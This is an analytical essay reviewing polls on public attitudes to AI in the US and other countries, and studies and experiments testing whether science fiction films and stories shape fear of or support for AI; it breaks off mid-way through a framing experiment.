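Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September and found that 64% said "too fast" and 8% said "too slow" (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Another 27% thought the pace was about right (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

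When Pew Research Center asked a similar question in February, it let people say they weren't sure, and 16% did. Even so, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, while 19% said about right and 2% too slowly, according to its *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The unsure people seem to be those who would otherwise have said "about right" or "too slowly", which suggests that "too quickly" is a fairly firm opinion. YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) mentions an even higher figure, 71%, from a poll of 9–11 May.

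In 2023, a smaller share of people thought AI was developing too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which uses data from the Sentience Institute's series of surveys on attitudes to AI, reports that 49% thought the pace was too fast, 30% thought it was fine, 19% were uncertain and 2.5% thought it was too slow. Pollsters worded the questions differently, but that probably doesn't explain the whole rise of about 14 points.

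People can think AI is moving too fast without wanting it gone. In September, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also describes a public that wants to slow AI development but not stop it. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same about promoting innovation.

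Survey answers about extinction depend heavily on the wording of the question. In September, Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, which adds up to the widely quoted 73%. But "could potentially" covers even unlikely outcomes, so someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in a thousand could reasonably be somewhat concerned, given what is at stake.

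A Politico poll that month produced a figure of 63%, which journalists described in different terms. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described it as fear. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a "moderate risk". Landymore (2026) used the strongest wording, in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, although a person can see a moderate risk without being terrified.

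Far fewer people think extinction is likely. Jain reported 27%, from a sample of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June. The polls differ in timing and sample, but most of the gap between 27% and 73% probably comes from the difference in wording between "likely" and "could potentially". An earlier Quinnipiac poll made respondents choose whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, with no option to say it might do both. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reported that 54% said it would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help.

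Quinnipiac also found in September that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. One would expect the reverse if people had taken their fears straight from *The Terminator*. The majority is closer to Mohiam's view in *Dune*, though most of them probably reached it through news about fraud, surveillance and war. Still, many respondents in a 15-country poll by the research firm Public First described AI that "takes control" as a major source of anxiety, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

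### Questions about superintelligence

The figures so far are about AI in general, and people mostly picture a chatbot when they hear the term. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom in late 2025. When interviewers began by asking what AI meant, participants generally talked about chatbots, and some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT". So a person who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may be thinking about students using chatbots for homework rather than about superintelligence.

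Two American polls from 2025 address superintelligent AI more directly. For the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which covers expert-level and superhuman AI, the firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October. Just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause. The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so a second source is useful. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports a survey of 1,509 adults from 30 July to 4 August, in which 67% favoured a temporary pause on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks", 16% opposed it and 17% were unsure.

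The two results agree well, but Verasight's question is easy to say yes to. It attributes the proposal to "some experts", and the pause would last only until stronger regulations were in place, so anyone who wants stronger regulations can support it without having a view on superintelligence. The question also sets a lower threshold for superintelligence than Bostrom does. About 36% of respondents strongly favoured the pause, which may be a better estimate of how many people hold the view firmly.

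Polling on data centres suggests how much such support can depend on the alternatives offered. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, a group that advocates AI regulation, found that 57% of voters favoured banning local data centres. When the question offered safety standards as an alternative, support for the ban fell to 38%. Only 6% wanted data centres with no AI rules at all. Voters wanted some kind of action, and the first question offered only a ban. The same could easily be true of support for a pause on superintelligence.

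AI Impacts, a research project, reviewed earlier American polls and found a similar spread of opinion on slowing AI down. When Public First offered the option of continuing at about the same pace, 39% took it, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to speed up. When Data for Progress asked people to choose between a message for slowing down and one against, 56% agreed with the message for it and 35% with the message against. The review also found three surveys in which 6%, 10% and 22% of people said AI was already smarter than humans, so for them a question about superhuman AI is about something that already exists.

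The big polls of 2026 have mostly gone back to asking about "AI" or "powerful AI systems", so the evidence on what Americans think of superintelligence specifically comes from a couple of surveys that are more than a year old. These suggest that most people do not want companies to build it without conditions. That finding does not establish whether they would want superintelligence if someone could show it was safe.

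### Ambivalent, divided or opposed

Like the midpoint of a good-or-bad scale, Pew's middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", doesn't separate ambivalent people from those who are only mildly concerned and mildly excited. Pew's February question about society was a little better because it separated people who expected equally positive and negative effects (31%) from people who weren't sure (13%). The 31% therefore excludes people with no opinion, but it still includes those who expect a little good and a little harm and don't much mind.

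While preparing its 2026 World Poll, Gallup asked 48 people whether thinking about AI's future made them feel more hopeful or more worried, but they wouldn't stick to the choice. One woman in India said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A man in South Africa was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but he was uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would kill people because "if it knows how we think, it knows our weaknesses". Gallup's account doesn't connect his fear to a film. He is fully ambivalent, but 48 interviews can't establish how common that is. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each feeling, which will let analysts count how many people report both, but not measure how strongly they feel them.

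Quinnipiac's March poll asked Americans about concern and excitement separately, which allows a rough estimate of how many feel both. Texas Scorecard's *Poll finds Americans are increasingly opposed to data center construction* (2026) reports that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. Because those figures add up to 115%, at least 15% of Americans must feel both, and the overlap can't be larger than the 35% who were excited.

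Some of the people who chose Pew's middle answer may be indifferent rather than ambivalent. Suppose that the 9% in Pew's survey who were more excited than concerned are all among the 35% in Quinnipiac's who were at least somewhat excited. That leaves 26% who could be equally excited and concerned, but 37% chose the middle answer. On this arithmetic, around three in ten of the people who chose it would not describe themselves as even somewhat excited. The two polls used different questions a few months apart, so the fraction is only a rough estimate.

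Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found that products and services using AI make an average of 51% of people excited and 50% nervous. Ipsos says these are often the same people. The published averages alone can't establish this, since they require an overlap of only 1%. Ipsos has the individual answers, which gives its claim some weight, but it doesn't say how many people "often" means.

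People's behaviour also suggests ambivalence. In August 2026, 48% of people who used AI every day said they were worried about it, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. Most of them presumably benefit from using it, although some may use it only because an employer expects them to.

The American public is mostly worried about AI, though a substantial minority of the worried also see something to look forward to. There are too few enthusiasts for the public to be divided into enthusiasts and opponents. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in either party was more excited. The parties differ more in how worried they are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll of 18–21 September,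 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. Many people would settle for slower development with rules, so the public isn't simply opposed to AI.

### What has changed since 2020

The public has become more negative about AI in recent years. Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, asked people in 2020, 2024 and 2026 to choose between a statement about AI's potential to improve life and one about its risks to their quality of life. The group reports in *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* that the share choosing risk has risen and the share choosing benefit has fallen. Pew Research Center's yearly question, reported in *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, gives a better idea of when this happened.

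| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Nearly all the change came between 2022 and 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. Ipsos found a sudden shift in its own survey at the same time, and connects it with the arrival of ChatGPT. Science fiction is a poor explanation for such a jump, because Americans had seen mostly the same films by 2023 as by 2022. It could still have contributed. ChatGPT may have made old stories about talking computers seem relevant for the first time, though a yearly poll could not detect this effect.

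Americans have become much more worried about AI's effect on jobs. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac's polls, and the share of workers who feared for their own jobs rose from 21% to 30%, according to GovTech's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). The share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed over roughly the same period, but people already in that group can become much more concerned without changing the result.

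Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes toward AI improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, most of all among young adults. According to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*, nearly four in ten adults in that poll said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Among people aged 18 to 29, it was nearly half. This fits the jobs explanation rather well, since young people are the ones looking for entry-level work. But in AIPI's poll of voters, concern was lowest among those under 35, at 41%, and highest among those 65 and over, at 73%. Older voters may be worrying about something other than employment.

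People who use AI are less negative about it than those who don't. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) reports that in March, 47% of all Americans expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of those who had seen AI used but never used it themselves. Yet AI use has spread quickly without improving public opinion of it. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never use AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025. People who already liked AI probably started using it first, though it may also be that using AI reassures people while the news alarms them.

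In September, 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and only 27% in the Gallup survey trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. It is hard to know whether this distrust makes people dislike AI or results from that dislike, because people who dislike a technology tend to think badly of whoever sells it.

Reported incidents seem to have had little effect on how much harm people expect from AI. Quinnipiac's September poll followed a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, but the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, slightly below the 55% in March. Perhaps people don't expect rogue agents to affect their daily lives. Repeating a question about human survival across polls would better test whether such reports change opinion.

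Liberals and conservatives have moved apart in their views of AI, which is hard to explain if the public is treated as a single audience. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. The Rutgers survey found a similar reversal in confidence that AI will act in the public interest. From late 2024 to August 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure barely changed. Liberals and conservatives have presumably seen much the same blockbusters and read about the same incidents, so politics better explains the divergence. President Trump has argued against slowing AI down, and people often take their view of an unfamiliar issue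 from the side they already support.

### Countries that share the films but not the mood

Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries, and in the median country 34% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that the figure for the United States was 50%, and only Italy matched it. India was at 19% and South Korea at 16%. Hollywood films reach audiences almost everywhere, so if they were the main source of fear, countries would probably be more alike.

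Low concern doesn't mean enthusiasm, however. In South Korea, 61% gave the middle answer, according to New Space Economy's *What does the world think about artificial intelligence* (2025), which leaves at most 23% who were more excited than concerned. The middle share was 55% in Japan and 53% in Germany. Anyone who thinks Astro Boy made the Japanese fond of intelligent machines has to explain why most of them didn't say they were more excited than concerned. The question again uses Pew's wording, so the Koreans who gave the middle answer could be deeply torn or not very interested.

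Comparing similar countries is more informative. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* covers Australia, Britain, Canada, the United States and five continental European countries, including Germany, France and Italy. People in the English-speaking countries were consistently more negative. American films are popular in all nine countries, so the films alone can't explain the difference. They might explain some of it if English speakers watch more of them, but English speakers also share news, social media and much political argument. In Pew's survey, however, Italians were as concerned as Americans. The results may differ partly because YouGov asked about the impact AI has had so far, while Pew asked about feelings toward its growing use.

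Wealth seems to matter too. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more people felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more afraid of the future. In the Public First poll, the United States and Canada were the most negative about what AI would do to society, followed by France, the United Kingdom and Germany, while Nigeria was the most positive, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. GZERO Media connects the pessimism with white-collar and entry-level jobs, and the optimism with hopes for economic growth. People in different countries may therefore have different things to gain and lose from AI, even if they watch the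 same films about it.

Public attitudes toward AI also change faster than a country's stock of films. The share of people who think AI products have more benefits than drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France between 2022 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Ipsos data. Americans became more concerned over much the same period. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) found that excitement about AI products in Britain fell by 8 points in one year, to 29%, with 62% nervous. Ipsos points to disappointment with what AI has delivered and a lack of trust. Only 37% of Britons trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data, compared with 47% across the 32 countries surveyed, and only 38% trust AI not to discriminate, compared with 55%.

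## Whether people who watch science fiction think differently about AI

Countries differ in many ways besides the films they show, so it makes more sense to compare people within one country. If science fiction causes much of the fear of AI, people who watch a lot of it should be more afraid of AI than people who rarely do, or at least less willing to support it. The best American data show little sign of this.

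### The same Americans, six months apart

Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and surveyed 1,205 of them again about six months later. In March they asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI. 48% gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers", 13% gave answers that fit the Pandora's box frame, such as AI taking over or spying on people, 11% mentioned science fiction, and 9% gave answers that fit the social progress frame. Only 1% gave answers that fit both frames, but this is weak evidence against ambivalence because many people wrote a single word.

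People thought of danger more often than progress, although news coverage at the time more often emphasized progress. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to give a Pandora's box answer. People who followed technology news were more likely to give one, and also more likely to give a social progress answer. People who named a fictional AI, most often from the *Terminator* films, supported AI about as much as comparable people who didn't.

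In the March survey, 67% of frequent science fiction viewers wanted more development of AI, compared with 55% of people who didn't watch science fiction, according to the University of Delaware, where Brewer works. Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the groups. Once the researchers allowed for gender, education, politics, news use and other characteristics, viewing was no longer significantly related to support.

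To study change, they combined three questions, on developing AI, funding research and banning AI, into a support score from 0 to 4. They then predicted each person's autumn score from the March score, media habits and background. Science fiction viewing was measured on a four-step scale, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. Each step up went with an autumn score 0.02 higher. The standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the estimate, was 0.03, so the result is indistinguishable from zero. Each step up in following technology news went with a score 0.10 higher, a difference of about 0.3 between the people who followed it least and most.

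A small effect is still possible. Within two standard errors, the difference between the lightest and heaviest viewers could be from about 0.1 lower to about 0.2 higher. A large loss of support over those six months is very unlikely.

But the panel is a weak test of cultivation, because it covered only six months and cultivation takes years. The researchers also held the March score constant, which removed any effect that films had already had. Someone who saw *The Terminator* in 1984 and has distrusted AI ever since would show no change in 2020. The March comparison does include those older effects, and viewers weren't more hostile there either, though that comparison has its own problems.

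The overall result also conceals two patterns that pull in opposite directions. Viewing went with more support among people who followed technology news, and with less support among people who often talked about technology with friends, family or co-workers. With news and talk each scored from 0 to 3, the published coefficients give:

change in support per step of viewing = 0.02 + 0.06 × news − 0.09 × talk

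The last column of the table shows the predicted difference in support between someone who watches science fiction nearly every day and someone who hardly watches it.

| Follows technology news | Talks about technology | Difference in support |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Rarely | +0.06 |
| Nearly every day | Rarely | +0.60 |
| Rarely | Nearly every day | −0.75 |
| Nearly every day | Nearly every day | −0.21 |

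For the average panel member, who scored 1.60 on news and 1.15 on talk, the two patterns almost exactly cancel out, and the formula gives about 0.01 per step.

Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly positive news encourages viewers to take the friendly machines seriously and to see the menacing ones as exaggerated. Conversation might do the opposite, because killer robots are more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. The researchers had predicted the pattern for news but not for conversation, and they didn't record what people talked about. Probably few real people fit the extreme cases, since someone who discusses technology every day will usually follow some news about it. Adding the interactions raised the share of variation the model explained only from 48.5% to 49.3%, and the researchers warn against making too much of them.

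This study found no overall relationship between watching science fiction and support for AI, although the two were associated among some viewers. Some later papers cite it as evidence that science fiction viewing is associated with support for AI, without that qualification.

### Measuring support and worry separately

An earlier survey seems to contradict the panel. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of the research, describes Liang and Lee's 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans. People who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. The relationship was moderate.

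The two results may be compatible, because Liang and Lee measured fear and Brewer and colleagues measured support. If science fiction made someone both more hopeful and more fearful about AI, they would score higher on fear, but their support might not change. Testing this would require measuring hope and fear in the same people.

In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues asked 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images (*Artists or art thieves?*, 2024). On scales from 0 to 4, the most frequent science fiction viewers scored 0.39 higher than the least frequent on support for AI art, and 0.21 higher on the belief that these programs would take artists' jobs and steal their styles. Frequent viewers held stronger opinions on both.

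This is the best evidence in these surveys that science fiction viewers might be more ambivalent about AI than other people, rather than more hostile. It isn't conclusive, because the extra support and the extra worry could come from different viewers. Image generators are also very different from superintelligence. And people who closely followed technology news showed the same combination more strongly, so a general interest in technology could explain the viewers' attitudes even if science fiction had no effect.

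Some respondents also saw a tweet from an artist who was "extremely concerned" about image generators. It reduced support more among those who watched a lot of science fiction, perhaps because the artist's worry fitted a story they knew from films.

Mind uploading, or copying a person's mind into a computer, is a useful comparison because it doesn't exist and some of the fiction about it is grim. In one episode of *Black Mirror*, a man keeps uploaded minds imprisoned as servants. Yet in a February 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more science fiction were more in favour of developing mind uploading. Support was about 0.3 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 for each step up a four-step viewing scale. Heavier viewers were not significantly more likely to expect mind uploading to happen.

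Transportation, or immersion in a story, didn't account for the extra support. Among people who watched the same amount of science fiction, those who felt more immersed in it were no keener on mind uploading, although they were keener on terraforming, which means making other planets habitable. However, the measure of immersion was crude, because it covered science fiction in general and automatically gave a zero to anyone who rarely watched it. Perhaps science fiction can make a technology attractive even while showing it go wrong, or perhaps people who like strange technologies also like science fiction.

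### Thinking that the fiction is realistic

Whether people believe the stories might matter more than how many they watch. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. People who said they got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got information from the news. Respondents could tick several sources and several abilities, so these links may only reflect some people's tendency to tick many boxes.

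Larger differences appeared when the researchers compared people who thought entertainment media represent AI realistically with people who disagreed.

| View of AI | Media are realistic | Media are not realistic |
|---|---|---|
| It could take over the world | 108 of 455 (24%) | 33 of 175 (19%) |
| It could replace human jobs | 247 of 455 (54%) | 120 of 175 (69%) |
| It could run surveillance on people | 207 of 455 (45%) | 104 of 175 (59%) |
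| Optimistic about its future | 300 of 362 (83%) | 77 of 121 (64%) |
| Could have affection for an AI | 153 of 361 (42%) | 23 of 149 (15%) |

Nader and colleagues describe the people in the middle column as 2.8 times more likely to be optimistic. That figure is an odds ratio, which divides that group's odds of being optimistic (300 to 62) by the other group's (77 to 44). Since 83% of the first group and 64% of the second were optimistic, the first group was only about 1.3 times as likely to be optimistic.

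The takeover result matters most for the science fiction explanation, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p value suggests. Nader and colleagues give a p value of .005, meaning that if the groups really thought alike, chance would produce a difference at least this large in only one of 200 surveys. The printed counts don't support this. Of the 630 people, 141 chose takeover. If their view of the media made no difference, about 102 of them would be in the larger group and 39 in the smaller, and the actual numbers were 108 and 33. A standard chi-square test on the four cells gives a statistic of 1.73 and a p value of about .19, so chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in five.

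The researchers may have included an unreported third group, the people who neither agreed nor disagreed that the media are realistic. If all 1,222 respondents answered, this group had 592 members, of whom 87, or 15%, thought AI could take over. A test on all three groups gives a p value of about .001, which is much closer to .005 but still doesn't match it. If the researchers did include the third group, most of the statistical significance would come from its members, who chose takeover least often. It remains uncertain whether people who believe the fiction expect a takeover more than people who reject it.

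The other differences are too large to be likely due to chance, and most of them don't fit the idea that fiction frightens people. Those who found science fiction realistic were more hopeful and less likely to mention jobs or surveillance. Their views about AI may also have influenced how realistic they found the fiction. A person who already thinks a machine could love someone will find *Her* more realistic, and a person who already expects an uprising will find *The Terminator* more realistic.

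### Who chooses to watch, and what they choose

A liking for technology may explain both what people watch and what they think of AI, a problem called self-selection. A clear example is *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, in which Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011) asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and measured their negative attitudes toward robots. People who had seen more of the films tended to be less negative, whether the robots in them were friendly or menacing. The correlation was −0.281, so the number of films seen accounts for about 8% of the variation in attitudes.

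Riek and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction films probably have an interest in technology already, so their attitudes toward robots may not come from the films. Of the participants, 132 were at a special London screening of *Blade Runner*, for which they had dressed up, and they answered the questions just before entering a room to see a real robot. When the researchers examined the films one at a time, none of the menacing ones had a significant relationship with attitudes. Only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *Wall-E*, all with friendly robots, had one, and it was small.

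Self-selection can also hide a negative effect. Suppose people who like technology start out one point more favourable to AI than everyone else, and the films they watch lower their favourability by one point. A survey would then find no difference between viewers and non-viewers, even though the films had an effect. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem in their panel by controlling for deference to scientists and reliance on technology, but neither is quite the same as liking technology.

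Opinions about AI can also affect what people watch. Someone who becomes excited about AI may start looking for films about it, and someone who becomes anxious may avoid them, or watch more of them to see how bad it could get. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring viewing before the change in opinion, but people's viewing habits in March 2020 may already have reflected opinions that were changing.

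Another difficulty is that Brewer and colleagues asked how often people watched science fiction shows and films, which counts watching *Star Trek* the same as watching *The Terminator*. Audiences see these works differently. In the survey by Nader and colleagues, 31% called the portrayal of AI in *Star Trek* positive and 7% negative, compared with 16% and 35% for the *Terminator* films. If one encourages people and the other frightens them, a measure that combines them could easily show no effect. Young and Carpenter separated them, and found more opposition to autonomous weapons among viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* than among viewers of *Star Trek*.

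Works can't always be sorted into friendly and menacing. Riek and colleagues classed Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* as a negative portrayal, while Brewer and colleagues give its robots as an example of a positive one. *Black Mirror* divided respondents, with 26% calling its portrayal of AI positive, 26% negative and 40% a mixture. *Ex Machina* would be just as hard to classify, since the answer depends on whether the viewer wants Ava to escape. Brewer and colleagues also asked about works on screen and not books, so someone who knew *Dune* only as a novel wouldn't count as having encountered it.

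### How people use the stories when they talk about AI

Asking people directly whether science fiction influenced them avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In early 2023, *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) found that 113 of 121 respondents thought science fiction had influenced their view of AI at least a little, including 16 who said it had influenced them extremely. The researchers recruited partly through online forums about science fiction and AI, and then through their own contacts, and 41 respondents had doctorates. People may also be poor judges of where their opinions came from.

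Interviews show in more detail how people use these stories. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students of non-technical subjects in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. They asked the students to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and asked separately what they expected to happen.

Students quickly mentioned *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* when describing a bad future, and about a third of the sample sometimes named only a film, assuming the interviewer would know the rest. Their good futures were vaguer or more modest, with better healthcare or robots that do the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories. That may be right, but disasters are probably also easier to describe than contentment. One student similarly said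 that a world where everyone is happy offers less drama.

Only two students thought science fiction was highly realistic, and six thought it was entirely unrealistic. Most thought it contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. The students tended to put the worst outcomes one or two centuries away, and a few had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative. These answers fit the ease-of-recall explanation better than cultivation, because the students could easily picture a disaster but didn't treat those images as information about what would happen.

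Fifty of the 60 mentioned science fiction without being prompted, compared with 11% in the American survey. The methods explain much of the gap. The Americans typed their first thought into a box, whereas the students talked for at least half an hour and had to invent a catastrophe. Seven of the eight students who said science fiction hadn't influenced them brought it up anyway. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that such people may draw on it without noticing, but people can also mention a film without having taken any belief from it. Pintér describes British focus groups on other new technologies, in which Hughes and Kitzinger found that people often referred to science fiction ironically or critically, to illustrate a point.

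The interviews also show that people can learn science fiction's plots without watching it, which weakens every comparison of viewers with non-viewers. Forty-five of the students said they didn't like science fiction, but they knew its plots from jokes, the internet and other people. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Surveys that treat such people as unexposed will underestimate whatever influence the stories have.

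ChatGPT seems to have given people a basis besides films for thinking about AI. The students interviewed in 2024–25 relied less on films and more on their own use of AI than the first group did, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Some thought the new programs made the old films more plausible, while others thought the programs showed how exaggerated the films were. The two groups were made up of different students, so the interviews can't show that anyone changed their mind. Pintér, who also co-wrote the interview study, notes a lack of research that follows people over long periods. The American panel lasted only six months and ended two years before ChatGPT came out.

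## Experiments that show people stories, images and labels from fiction

Surveys of viewers are hard to interpret because people choose what they watch. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning at random what each person sees. In the experiments that used fiction, friendly fictional robots made real robots seem less strange, while pictures of hostile robots had little effect on their own. No published experiment seems to have used *Dune* or *Ex Machina*, or to have tested whether fiction changes opinions of superintelligence. The closest evidence is about care robots, AI in general, autonomous weapons and political violence.

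### Friendly robots on screen and on the page

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested the effect of a whole film by randomly assigning students to watch one of two little-known films from 2012. *Robot and Frank* is about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is unrelated to robots and follows journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. After the researchers excluded people who missed the follow-up or already knew one of the films, 56 students remained, 29 of whom had watched the robot film.

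After the screening, the students answered questions about humanlike robots that help elderly people. Their answers gave three scores, each on a five-point scale. Clarity measured how well they felt they understood what such a robot could do. Self-link measured how well the idea of using one fitted their principles and self-image. Willingness measured whether they would use one, for example in their own old age. They answered the same questions online about two weeks later.

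| | Right after the film | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the robot film on clarity | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Rise in self-link that went with one more point of clarity | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Rise in willingness that went with one more point of self-link | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Indirect effect on willingness | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Total effect on willingness | 0.16 (p = .54) | 0.12 (p = .65) |

The robot film raised clarity by a full point, and nearly all of that increase lasted two weeks. The film had no detectable overall effect on willingness, as the difference of 0.16 points was well within what chance would produce.

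Appel and colleagues put more weight on the indirect effect, which is the product of the three steps in the table: 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 = 0.30. Its 95% confidence interval, 0.07 to 0.70, excludes zero. They conclude that the film made the robots easier to understand, which made them seem more compatible with the students' own lives, and that this made the students more willing to use them.

This is weaker evidence than a total effect would be, because the researchers randomised only the first step. They randomly assigned who saw the robot film, but not who felt clear about robots or who found them compatible with their principles. Students who already liked gadgets might score high on all three measures, which would make the second and third steps look positive even if explaining robots to someone did nothing to make them want one. The last two measures also overlap, since a student who agrees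 that care robots fit her principles has nearly agreed to use one. A total effect avoids these problems because it compares willingness between two randomly assigned groups.

The film's total effect on willingness, 0.16, is the sum of its effects through all routes. The chain through clarity and self-link contributes 0.30, and the part that bypasses both measures contributes 0.03, so the remaining routes must contribute about −0.17. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can also put people off it. If so, the film gave students reasons both for and against care robots, as one would expect of a story that produces ambivalence. But the total has a standard error of 0.25, so the −0.17 could easily be noise.

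Even the rise in clarity is less impressive than it sounds, because one question was whether students could name chores that a service robot might do for elderly people, and half of them had just watched a robot look after an elderly man. Students found the two films equally absorbing, and the results did not depend on how absorbed they were. Appel and colleagues warn that a film portraying technology as the dangerous result of human pride might have a more negative effect.

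A short story can change how people react to a robot in front of them. Mara and Appel (2015), in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, had 75 people interact with Telenoid, a puppet-sized humanlike robot. Beforehand, some read a short story about it, some read a factual leaflet, and the rest read nothing. The story's readers found the robot less eerie than either of the other groups did. The difference from the leaflet group suggests that the story had an effect that plain information didn't. The experiment took place in an Austrian technology museum, and the person operating the robot didn't know what each participant had read (OnFiction, *Research Bulletin*, 2015).

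Telenoid transmits a human operator's voice, expressions and gestures, so the participants were in effect talking to a person through an odd-looking machine. The result is therefore about appearance and provides little evidence about fear of a machine's intentions. Mara, Ogawa and colleagues (2013) had earlier reported, in *Tell me your story, robot*, that people thought an android more useful and were more willing to adopt one when they met it as a fictional character. Familiarity may explain much of the effect in both cases, because most people have never met an android and a story gives them some idea of what to expect.

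### Pictures of Skynet and the words "killer robots"

People who blame science fiction for the fear of AI usually have hostile machines in mind. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested pictures of such machines on the 1,936 American adults in Brewer and colleagues' March 2020 survey. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group then read a "social progress" sentence about AI making people safer and solving many of the world's problems. Another read a "Pandora's box" sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither.

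The researchers also randomly assigned participants to see no picture, two familiar virtual assistants (an Amazon Echo Dot and the Siri logo), two real personal robots, or menacing AIs from films. The menacing pictures were the Skynet logo with a Terminator robot, and Ultron from *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. Four texts and four picture conditions made 16 groups. All participants then answered the questions used to calculate the 0-to-4 support score.

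| Text | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both frames | 2.55 |
| No frame | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

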